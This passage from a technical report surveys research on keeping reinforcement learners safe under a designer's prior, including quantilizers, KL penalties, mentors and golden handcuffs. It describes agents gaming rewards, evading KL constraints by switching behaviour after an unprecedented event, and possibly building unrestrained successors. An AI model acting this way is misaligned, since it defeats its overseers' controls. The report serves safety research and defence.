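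The measured damage was smaller than this story suggests. Golivand and colleagues counted how many rules for good play the finished policy satisfied. The language model GPT-5 wrote the rules. The agent satisfied all three rules without help, with the advice alone and with reward shaping alone, but only two when it had both. When they added a monkey that attacks the agent, the agent satisfied one of four rules in every case. The loop is a useful example of how advice can go wrong, but the scores are only slight evidence of how often it does.

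*EAPO* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2025) ran a related test on language models, giving a small model answers from a larger one on competition mathematics problems. The small model averaged 42.5 alone and 49.4 with three randomly chosen expert answers. When the researchers picked wrong answers wherever they could, so that more than half were wrong, it averaged 42.8. With messages that had no content, it averaged 42.9. Bad advice removed the benefit but did not push the model below its score alone. However, the small model was not trained during this test, so the result is weak evidence of what a learner would absorb from a bad expert over many updates.

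### Why influence can outlast withdrawal

The simplest reason is that the learner never tried the alternative. In the critic-gating example, the robot valued the shortcut at 0.8 and the untried corridor at 0. Suppose that after the designer withdraws the utility policy, the robot picks one of its three options at random on 5% of trips. It then takes the corridor about once in 60 trips. With a learning rate of 0.1, it needs 16 corridor trips to raise the corridor's estimated value above 0.8. The robot therefore keeps preferring the shortcut for about 960 trips and has about nine accidents in that time. If the designer reduced random exploration to zero along with the bias, the robot would never switch.

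A neural network can also fail to learn from evidence it has. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning. They let a learner collect 100 steps of experience with a simulated four-legged robot, updated its networks 100,000 times on those steps, and then resumed normal training. The learner had still not recovered after almost a million further steps.

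In a second experiment, a learner updated nine times per step instead of once performed poorly. A new, untrained learner with the same settings was then given the first learner's replay buffer. It improved quickly and approached the best possible performance, so the data had been good enough. The proposed remedy is to reset some or all of the network's layers at intervals and keep the buffer. On a set of continuous control tasks, this raised the average score of SAC from 501 to 656.

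These learners had no utility policy, but a biased learner's earliest data come largely from a utility policy, so the same overfitting would preserve the designer's preferences. Giving the buffer to a new learner can help locate the problem. If the new learner does well, the problem was in the old network. If it repeats the old mistake, the buffer probably lacks the alternatives, and a reset won't supply them. A reset also makes the learner perform badly for up to a few thousand steps while it relearns, which may be acceptable in a simulator but not on a real robot.

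A third cause is a belief that keeps the agent from running the test that would refute it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that this can happen to AIXI, a theoretical agent that starts with a Bayesian prior over all computable environments and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. For any computable policy π and any small number ε > 0, there is a "dogmatic prior" under which AIXI keeps following π as long as it expects π to earn more than ε, with total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

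The proof starts from an ordinary mixture of environments, ξ, and adds an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν gives it no reward for the rest of time. The new prior gives ν and ξ weights in the ratio 1 to ε. As long as the agent follows π, both predict the same observations, so no observation changes the ratio. Departing from π earns nothing if ν is true and at most 1 if ξ is true, which gives an expected value of at most

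ε/(1 + ε) < ε.

Following π is worth more than ε, so the agent never departs.

The delivery robot can get stuck with a much less extreme belief. Suppose it believes, with probability p, that a single trip off the shortcut will end all future rewards. Staying on the shortcut earns 0.8 per trip, and leaving it for the corridor has an expected value of (1 − p) × 1.0, so the robot stays whenever p is above 0.2. Trips on the shortcut give no evidence about whether the belief is true, so p stays the same however many the robot makes.

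*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the theorem to classes of environments that do not contain the agent's own mixture. The result applies when a designer puts U into a Bayesian prior and relies on data to correct it, but it doesn't apply directly to a learner whose bias falls on a schedule, because the schedule removes the bias regardless of the evidence.

Leike and Hutter point to extra exploration as a remedy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, which works like the posterior sampling of Tang and colleagues. With p = 0.5, the robot would soon draw an environment in which the corridor is harmless and try it. But if the warning was correct, the robot would lose everything on that one trip. The designer can't distinguish a dogmatic prior from a true warning through shortcut trips alone, and so needs other evidence, such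 as results from a simulator, before ordering the trip.

### When training looks healthy

A learner held back by any of these causes may have normal training curves. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for learning that proceeds or settles normally while its result stays systematically away from an independent objective. They trained a simulated one-legged robot, Hopper, with PPO on the true reward, then added a bias that remained until training ended at 1.75 million steps. The bias was either a fixed error in the reward or a disturbance to the estimates of how good each action was. Over five runs of each, the true return fell while the policy kept updating with no sign of numerical trouble.

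This supports the narrow point that training can be active and orderly while the learner pursues the wrong goal. Zhang and colleagues say that they did not establish convergence in the Hopper runs. The bias also stayed in place until the end, like a bonus that the designer never removes, so the experiment doesn't show whether a learner recovers once the bias is removed. A designer who plotted R separately would have seen it fall.

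Their medical example is more worrying because testing on new images also failed to reveal the problem. They selected X-rays so that every patient with an enlarged heart had been imaged in one position and every healthy patient in another. The trained model was 97.9% accurate on new images selected in the same way, but only about 40% accurate when the researchers broke the link between position and diagnosis. A designer who evaluates a robot only in the states that the utility policy led it to may get a similarly misleading high score.

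Zhang and colleagues also tested a correction on 19 runs of an artificial search problem where the model wrongly ranked one region above another. Adding a few measurements aimed at that ranking corrected it more effectively than adding the same number of general ones. The researchers knew the truth and which judgement to test, so the method can't find unknown errors. But a designer who suspects that a preference in U is wrong has good reason to test it directly. The robot would learn from 16 deliberate corridor trips what it would otherwise learn from about 960 trips of random exploration.

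### Tests for a finished learner

Before accepting a learner, the designer should run it without the utility policy or any bonus or prior influencing its actions. Song and colleagues evaluated their trained models this way, without access to experts. A drop in R shows that the learner still depends on help. The test misses mistakes that the learner has absorbed into its own policy. For example, a robot that never tried the corridor earns 0.8 with or without the utility policy. The test can't be used on residual learners at all, so the designer has to judge the complete agent.

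A twin run trains the same learner for the same number of steps with no bias, as Rietz and colleagues did with their learner from scratch. Comparing the two measures outcome safety directly, and it shows that the robot that never tried the corridor falls short, because its twin earns 1.0. The comparison needs several runs with the bias and several without. If returns have a standard deviation of 10% between runs, five runs of each give the difference a standard error of about 6%, so a 12% shortfall would be borderline. The twin is also a weak standard on hard tasks. If it never earns any reward, any biased learner that earns some reward beats it, including one stuck far below the best policy. If random exploration is dangerous, the twin has to run in a simulator, whose errors may hide the difference.

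The third test repeats training with an altered U, for example one that favours the corridor. If R has taken over, the two learners should earn about the same. In the CartPole experiment, the choice of U determined the score of the plain sum but made little difference to the learned blend. The designer should compare rewards as well as behaviour, since two learners may choose different but equally good routes. The test covers only the alteration the designer thought of. If both versions of U rule out a third route that is better than either, both learners will miss it and their scores will agree.

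Finally, the designer can list the states where the action with the highest U differs from the action with the highest Q-value, starting with frequently visited states where the two actions' Q-values differ most. Running each action several times from the same state then shows whether U or Q ranks them correctly under R. Errors in the critic can keep a state off the list. If the robot has never tried the corridor, its critic still values the corridor at 0, so U and the critic agree on the shortcut and the state doesn't appear. The list should therefore show how often the learner has tried each action, and the designer should test rarely tried actions even where U and Q agree. The list will still omit states that the learner never reached.

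### Changing the utility

A rule that is wrong in some states may need a condition rather than a new weight. Golivand and colleagues let their agent ask for advice up to three times in Kangaroo, in the states where it was least certain. In the version with the monkey, the agent satisfied three of the four rules, compared with one when the advice was given in advance. When the adviser also named the facts that justified the action, the agent satisfied all four. In a submarine game, for example, low oxygen justified surfacing, so that advice applied whenever oxygen was low, whatever else was on the screen. A designer can use disagreements similarly, by asking which fact about the state makes U's recommendation wrong there and adding it to U as a condition. If no such fact is apparent, lowering β in those states at least weakens the recommendation.

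After changing U, the designer can reuse old experience if the buffer stores R separately, but any stored rewards that include the old U need recalculating. Restarting the networks removes behaviour learned under the old U, and targeted trials supply alternatives that the buffer lacks. The designer should also set aside some states before the repair and test the new U on them, because a utility corrected one disagreement at a time may fit only the cases the designer inspected.

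## Limiting harm, and deciding when to keep the prior

Repairing U can improve the final policy, but it cannot undo accidents that have already happened. Suppose the utility policy always takes the shortcut, and its share of the delivery robot's trips falls linearly from 1 to 0 over 1,000 trips. The robot would then take the shortcut about 500 times, with five expected accidents and only a 0.7% chance of none, even if the final policy is perfect.

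The expected number of accidents would fall to 0.1 only if the utility policy were limited to 10 trips. But the learner would then go back to exploring at random, which alone led to one expected accident in the first example. To do better, the designer needs something that responds to accidents, such as a record of them, a policy that avoids them or a person who can step in.

### A guide trained to avoid harm

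Some unsafe actions do no damage in a simulator or a laboratory. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) uses such a controlled setting to train a guide before the real task begins. The guide receives a cost signal, for example 1 for each unsafe event, but no task reward. A policy counts as safe if its expected discounted cost per episode stays below a threshold. Within that limit, the guide earns a hand-written reward for the distance it moves at each step, so that it explores instead of standing still. The guide therefore resembles a utility policy whose designer knows about the harm but not about the task.

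In the real task, a new learner, the student, trains on R under a cost limit. A penalty pulls it towards the guide's actions, and this penalty gets stronger when the student is unsafe and weaker when it is safe. The guide also takes some of the actions. Yang and colleagues compared a linear schedule, which gradually hands control to the student, with a "control switch". With the switch, the student starts every episode, and the guide takes over for the rest of it as soon as a cost occurs.

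They prove that a policy that is safe in the controlled setting is also safe in the real task, under three assumptions. The two settings must have the same actions, the controlled setting's cost limit must be no looser than the real task's, and the controlled setting's description of each state must preserve expected future costs. The theorem covers the guide acting alone, so the evidence that the student and guide are safe together comes from experiments.

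The experiments used three simulated navigation tasks with hazards, and ten runs per method. The control switch kept behaviour within the cost limit throughout training. The only other method to do so had an expert trained on the real task. The linear schedule did not stay safe in the two harder tasks, and learners that started from scratch broke the limit early in all three. Starting the student as a copy of a pre-trained safe policy didn't help, probably because the policy had trouble adapting to a new reward.

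For the delivery robot, the control switch would react too late, because the first harm it could detect is the accident itself. The switch suits harms that build up over an episode, such as repeated light contact with obstacles. A limit on average harm can also be too loose. If the designer allows 0.005 accidents per trip, a robot that takes the shortcut half the time still counts as safe. The simulator also has to reproduce the accidents on the shortcut, and the designer may not know about them.

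### Asking a mentor

Without a realistic simulator, the learner can find out which actions are dangerous only by trying them or by asking. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example. In one environment, action a earns a reward of 1 every time, while action b permanently traps the learner in a state with no reward. In a second environment, the actions are swapped. A learner that doesn't know which environment it is in has no safe way to find out, so no algorithm can do well in both.

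Kosoy's agent can delegate an action to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the environment and the advisor's policy. At intervals it draws a hypothesis according to the hypotheses' current probabilities and follows the best policy for the one drawn. Before each action, it delegates if any hypothesis it hasn't discarded implies that the advisor would never take that action.

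The guarantee requires that the advisor never take an action that destroys long-run value, and that in every state it take an optimal action with probability above some ε. The agent can then approach the best possible reward even if the advisor is otherwise mediocre. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the bound on the number of delegations grows in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4), so a planning horizon 16 times as long only doubles the bound. The bounds also grow quickly with the number of hypotheses, which must include the true environment.

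A utility policy rarely meets these conditions. A softened policy gives every action some probability, including the fatal ones, so it fails wherever a fatal action is available. A planner that always returns the action with the highest U meets the conditions only if that action is optimal in every state. A designer using U as an advisor should therefore remove the actions known to be dangerous, then choose randomly among the rest, favoring those with high U.

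*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that in general an agent must either query its mentor constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The paper avoids this result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that must also earn reward and that never see the same state twice. The agent asks for help in states unlike those it has seen, and assumes that what it learned in one state is less reliable in less similar states. Its query rate and its average loss relative to the mentor both approach zero.

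That can take a very long time. If n numbers describe a state, the bound on total loss over T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constants, the bound on average loss after a million steps is about 0.03 for n = 1 and 0.53 for n = 10.

### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that becomes reluctant to try anything new because it has done well so far. Its actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent can gain little by trying something new and believes it could lose a lot. This resembles the dogmatic prior of the previous section, except that the designer creates the pessimism on purpose and provides a mentor to offset it.

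At each step, the agent computes the highest value it can expect under its beliefs. If this is −1 or lower, a mentor acts instead. If p is the probability that all future rewards will be −L, the expected value is at most

1 − (L + 1)p,

so the mentor takes over once p reaches 2/(L + 1). With L = 999, a probability of 0.2% is enough.

The agent's prior covers every computable environment, weighted towards those with short descriptions. For any simple event that has never happened, some short program predicts that the event will be followed by −L forever, and past experience cannot rule that program out. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2^(K + C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises a given event and C is a constant, the agent's own optimising policy will never be the first to take an action that completes that event. Each additional bit of K doubles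 the L that the designer needs.

In the robot example, "the robot takes the shortcut" is a simple event, so a large enough L keeps the agent off the shortcut as long as no mentor takes it. Each time a mentor takes it, the protection weakens, so a utility policy that prefers the shortcut would be the wrong mentor.

The mentors also take over at random times so the agent can learn from them. This happens less and less often, and the agent eventually does at least as well as its best mentor almost all the time. But with a discount factor of 0.99, mentors on the published schedule would still act on about 70% of steps around the millionth step and about 25% around the billionth. The agent is also uncomputable, and Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments. They acknowledge that it avoids good novelty along with bad, and that it might build a successor without the handcuffs.

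### When U covers a harm that R omits

So far, the utility policy has caused the accidents. Now suppose the designer knows about the accidents and writes a U that assigns 1 to the corridor and 0 to both the shortcut and waiting. R does not account for accidents and assigns 1.0 to the shortcut, 0.8 to the corridor and 0 to waiting. With a softened prior at β = 2 and a KL penalty of strength α, the calculation is the same as before with the routes swapped.

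| α | Corridor | Shortcut | Expected accidents per 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 13% | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 50% | 5 |
| 0.05 | 12% | 88% | 8.8 |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 10 |

The two routes are again equally likely at α = 0.1. At this point the learner in the original example began to overcome the designer's mistake, but here withdrawing the prior brings the accidents back. The training curve would look the same in both cases, with R rising as α falls.

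A larger α alone cannot prevent every accident, because the robot then follows the prior, which gives the shortcut a probability of 11%. The designer also has to make the prior more confident. With α = 1 and β = 7, the robot takes the shortcut on about one trip in 900 and has about one accident in 90,000 trips. Such confidence kept an earlier learner from discovering a better route, but it is useful here because it keeps the robot from rediscovering a dangerous one.

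If the designer can record accidents and assign them a penalty, it is better to correct R. With one accident in 100 trips, a penalty of more than 20 per accident outweighs the shortcut's advantage of 0.2. Training on the corrected R then leads the robot to the corridor, and the designer can withdraw U. However, a learner needs many trips to estimate the effect of such rare accidents, so the prior should stay in place until then.

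### Withdrawal or permanent restraint

Withdrawing U over time is suitable when R is trusted and U is doubtful, because the learner ends up following R. If U is trusted and R is doubtful, it is better to keep U as a permanent restraint, so that it blocks what R would wrongly reward. The learned expert share and similar rules compare policies by R, so they are suitable only in the first case.

The designer can trust part of U without trusting all of it. If U is right about accidents but wrong about which route is faster, for example, it makes sense to split it into two parts, keep the part about accidents and withdraw the part about speed.

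| | U is reliable about the harm | U is doubtful about the harm |
|---|---|---|
| R includes the harm | Withdraw U once the learner has enough data on the harm | Withdraw U |
| R omits the harm | Keep the part of U that covers the harm | Find another source of information before letting the robot act |

In the last case, no value of α helps, because the learner follows U's mistake if the bias is strong and R's if it is weak. If U and R also agree, as they would if both favoured the shortcut, the designer can't find the mistake by comparing them. The designer needs outside evidence, such as a long record of trips by an existing controller. If that controller has used the corridor 10,000 times without an accident, the designer can be 95% confident that the risk of an accident is below about 0.03% per trip. Without such evidence, the robot should stay in a simulator, act only where people can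 reverse its mistakes, or ask a person whenever it meets an unfamiliar choice.

Permanently keeping a learner close to a trusted policy also has weaknesses. The following results show how much this protects a designer when the learner maximises a flawed R.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer as a safer alternative to maximising a utility with missing terms, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains. A quantilizer ranks a base policy's possible actions by a score, then picks one at random from the top fraction q, weighting each action by its probability under the base policy. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a formal definition that also uses these weights to divide probability among tied actions. Here the utility policy would be the base policy and R the score.

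A quantilizer makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the base policy. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the base policy's, for any measure of harm that is never negative. This is true even if the designer doesn't know what that measure is.

Suppose the utility policy takes the corridor on 99% of trips and the shortcut on 1%, and has one accident in 10,000 trips. With q = 0.1, the bound allows one in 1,000. R ranks the shortcut first, so the whole 1% falls into the top tenth, and the quantilizer takes the shortcut on 10% of trips, which brings accidents up to the limit. Average reward rises only from 0.802 to 0.82, while accidents increase tenfold. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer always takes the shortcut.

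The bound applies to a single choice. An agent that quantilizes each step separately can multiply the probability of a sequence by 1/q at every step, a total factor of about a million after 20 steps with q = 0.5. The agent should instead quantilize over whole plans, although these are harder to list and rank.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where the trusted distribution comes from and how the designer can estimate its expected cost. It also warns that it is tempting to loosen the setting for acceptable risk, because doing so seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. In the robot example, each reduction in q raises R, and accidents are so rare that the designer may lower q several times before seeing one.

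### KL penalties to a predictive model

Language models are often trained with a KL penalty towards a base policy that predicts human text. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty becomes unreliable when the base policy is only a Bayesian prediction of a trusted policy.

Part of the problem is that KL divergences do not add up like distances. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, but the predictor is uncertain and gives it a probability of 1%. The person's policy then has a divergence of only about 0.01 from the predictor. A learner that copies the predictor exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person, because the learner sometimes takes an action the person never takes.

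The main theorem concerns new situations. For every hypothesis about how the person behaves, the predictor also includes one that agrees with it until some unprecedented event and then switches to earning nearly maximal reward. If describing the switch takes Δ extra bits, this second hypothesis starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. Training on data from before the event doesn't change this ratio, because the two hypotheses make the same predictions until then. A learner can therefore wait for the event and switch to the reward-maximising policy with a total KL divergence of about Δ bits, however long it then follows that policy. For Δ = 20, this is about 14 nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms.

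Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with a language model, Mixtral, as the base policy. The agent played a teacher in a conversation and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. With a KL budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, because an empty exchange counts as neutral and reliably earns half the maximum reward. It used much of its budget early to establish the silence, and staying silent then added very little KL divergence. With 10 nats, it stayed silent less consistently.

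A budget of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour with a probability of about one in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep silent like this. Another language model rated the base policy's conversations above the 20-nat agents' in 89% of comparisons and above the 10-nat agents' in 85%. The effect did not weaken in longer conversations. But the silence was bad, not catastrophic, and the experiment did not test the claim that near-maximal reward has a short description. The theorem also concerns an ideal predictor that nobody can build.

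Much of this does not apply to an explicit utility policy. The designer can compute its action probabilities exactly, so there is no gap between the trusted policy and a prediction of it. An action the utility policy rules out stays ruled out. The gap returns if the designer trains a neural network to imitate the utility policy and uses the network as the prior.

The one-time penalty does carry over to softened policies. Suppose the prior assigns 1% probability to driving through a door into a part of the building that the designer never considered, where U is the same for every action. A learner that always goes through diverges from the prior by about 4.6 nats at the door. Inside, each choice among three actions adds at most 1.1 nats. The designer should therefore look at the total divergence over a whole trip, because the average per step can be low even when the learner has made one decisive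 departure.

Cohen and colleagues also propose a cautious imitator as a remedy. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted person gives it. These probabilities usually sum to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with probability equal to the shortfall. With high probability, a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the trusted person. No practical version of the imitator exists yet.

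A designer with several plausible utilities could use the same idea. If one utility favours the shortcut and another the corridor, both at β = 2, the lowest probability either gives each of the three options is 11%, and the robot asks for help on 68% of trips. This is cumbersome, but the designer can use it when no single U is trustworthy, as long as one of the candidates is right.

### Measuring where the learner goes

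*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a more hopeful result. It assumes that the training reward has a correlation r > 0 with the true reward, measured over the states and actions that a base policy visits. In this report's terms, the training reward is R, the true reward expresses the intended objective, and the utility policy can serve as the base policy.

Their theorem gives a lower bound on how much a policy improves on the base:

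(gain in true reward)/σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in R)/σ_R − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

The σ values are standard deviations under the base policy. The χ² divergence is the average of μ(s, a)/μ₀(s, a) − 1 over the states and actions the new policy visits, where μ and μ₀ measure how often the new policy and the base policy visit each state and action. A higher R counts in the new policy's favour, and departing from familiar behaviour counts against it.

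In the robot example, suppose the intended objective is R minus 50 per accident, which makes the shortcut worth 0.5. The softened utility policy at β = 2 takes the corridor on 79% of trips and splits the rest between the shortcut and waiting. On these trips, R correlates at 0.82 with the intended objective, because waiting scores lowest on both.

| New policy | χ² | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual change |
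|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor 86%, shortcut 14% | 0.13 | At least +0.05 | +0.07 |
| Always the corridor | 0.27 | At least −0.02 | +0.12 |
| Always the shortcut | 8.4 | At least −0.20 | −0.18 |

The bound lets the learner use the correct information in R, that waiting is worthless, but does not justify following R all the way to the shortcut. It is also conservative, since it cannot certify the best policy in the table, and it depends on the base policy. If the utility policy never waited, R and the intended objective would rank the only two routes in opposite orders, so their correlation would be −1 and the theorem would not apply.

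To apply the theorem, Laidlaw and colleagues maximise R minus a penalty of λ√χ², with λ = σ_R√(1 − r²). At a correlation of 0.82, λ is 0.57σ_R, and at 0.99 it is 0.14σ_R. The designer has to guess r, because measuring it requires the true reward. A second network estimates the divergence by learning to distinguish the learner's states and actions from the base policy's. *Correlated Proxies* also shows that penalties on actions alone, such as the usual KL penalty, cannot provide such a guarantee in general, because small changes in action can lead to very different states over time.

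This happened in a simulation of insulin treatment, where R gave too much weight to the price of insulin. Slightly lower doses looked much like the base policy's actions but eventually moved the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The table shows the median true reward over five runs in four simulated tasks.

| Task | Base policy | Training on R alone | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions |
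|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin treatment (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Training on R alone produced a much worse policy than the base policy in all four tasks. In traffic control, for example, R rewarded average speed, so the controlled cars blocked a motorway entrance to keep the traffic on the motorway moving. Training with the χ² penalty improved on the base policy in every task. But these results use the best penalty strength for each method, chosen by true reward, which a designer normally cannot measure. The results were less sensitive to the strength with the χ² penalty than with penalties on actions, so a wrong guess does less harm.

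Laidlaw and colleagues study a learner that stays near a base policy permanently, so their work supports keeping a utility policy in place when R is flawed but still informative. The prior over actions described earlier compares the learner with the utility policy one decision at a time. Their work also implies that a permanent restraint should compare the states the two reach.

### Rare and extreme rewards

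A KL penalty can also fail when R's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the training reward as the sum of the true value and an error. If the error is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies earn an arbitrarily high training reward with a KL divergence close to zero and no more true value than the base policy.

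For example, suppose the error exceeds any number x above 1 with probability 1/x³. A learner that finds the trips with errors above 1,000 and takes them 1% of the time adds at least 10 to its average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. If it instead takes trips with errors above a million once in 100,000 times, it still adds at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. The learner therefore needs to change its behaviour less to get this gain when the errors it seeks are rarer and more extreme.

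The χ² divergence is about 100,000 in the first case and 100 million in the second, so a χ² penalty grows where the KL penalty vanishes. In general, a change in policy cannot shift the average error by more than the error's standard deviation times √χ². This bound gives no protection if the error is so heavy-tailed that it has no finite standard deviation.

The KL penalty works much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that, in this case, the true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided it has no upper limit. The two language reward models they examined were mostly consistent with light tails. In one test, using the highest-scoring text from a search for 1% of outputs would have increased the KL divergence by 13 nats and the reward by only 0.03. They caution that real errors are probably not independent of the true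 value, and that training could produce the harmful policies but won't necessarily do so.

The delivery robot's R lies between 0 and 1, so this failure cannot happen to it. It could happen if R were distance divided by time and a faulty clock sometimes recorded a time near zero. Capping R at a value that no ordinary trip exceeds would remove the heavy tail. But the cap would not prevent the accidents on the shortcut, because R there is 1.0, well within any sensible cap.
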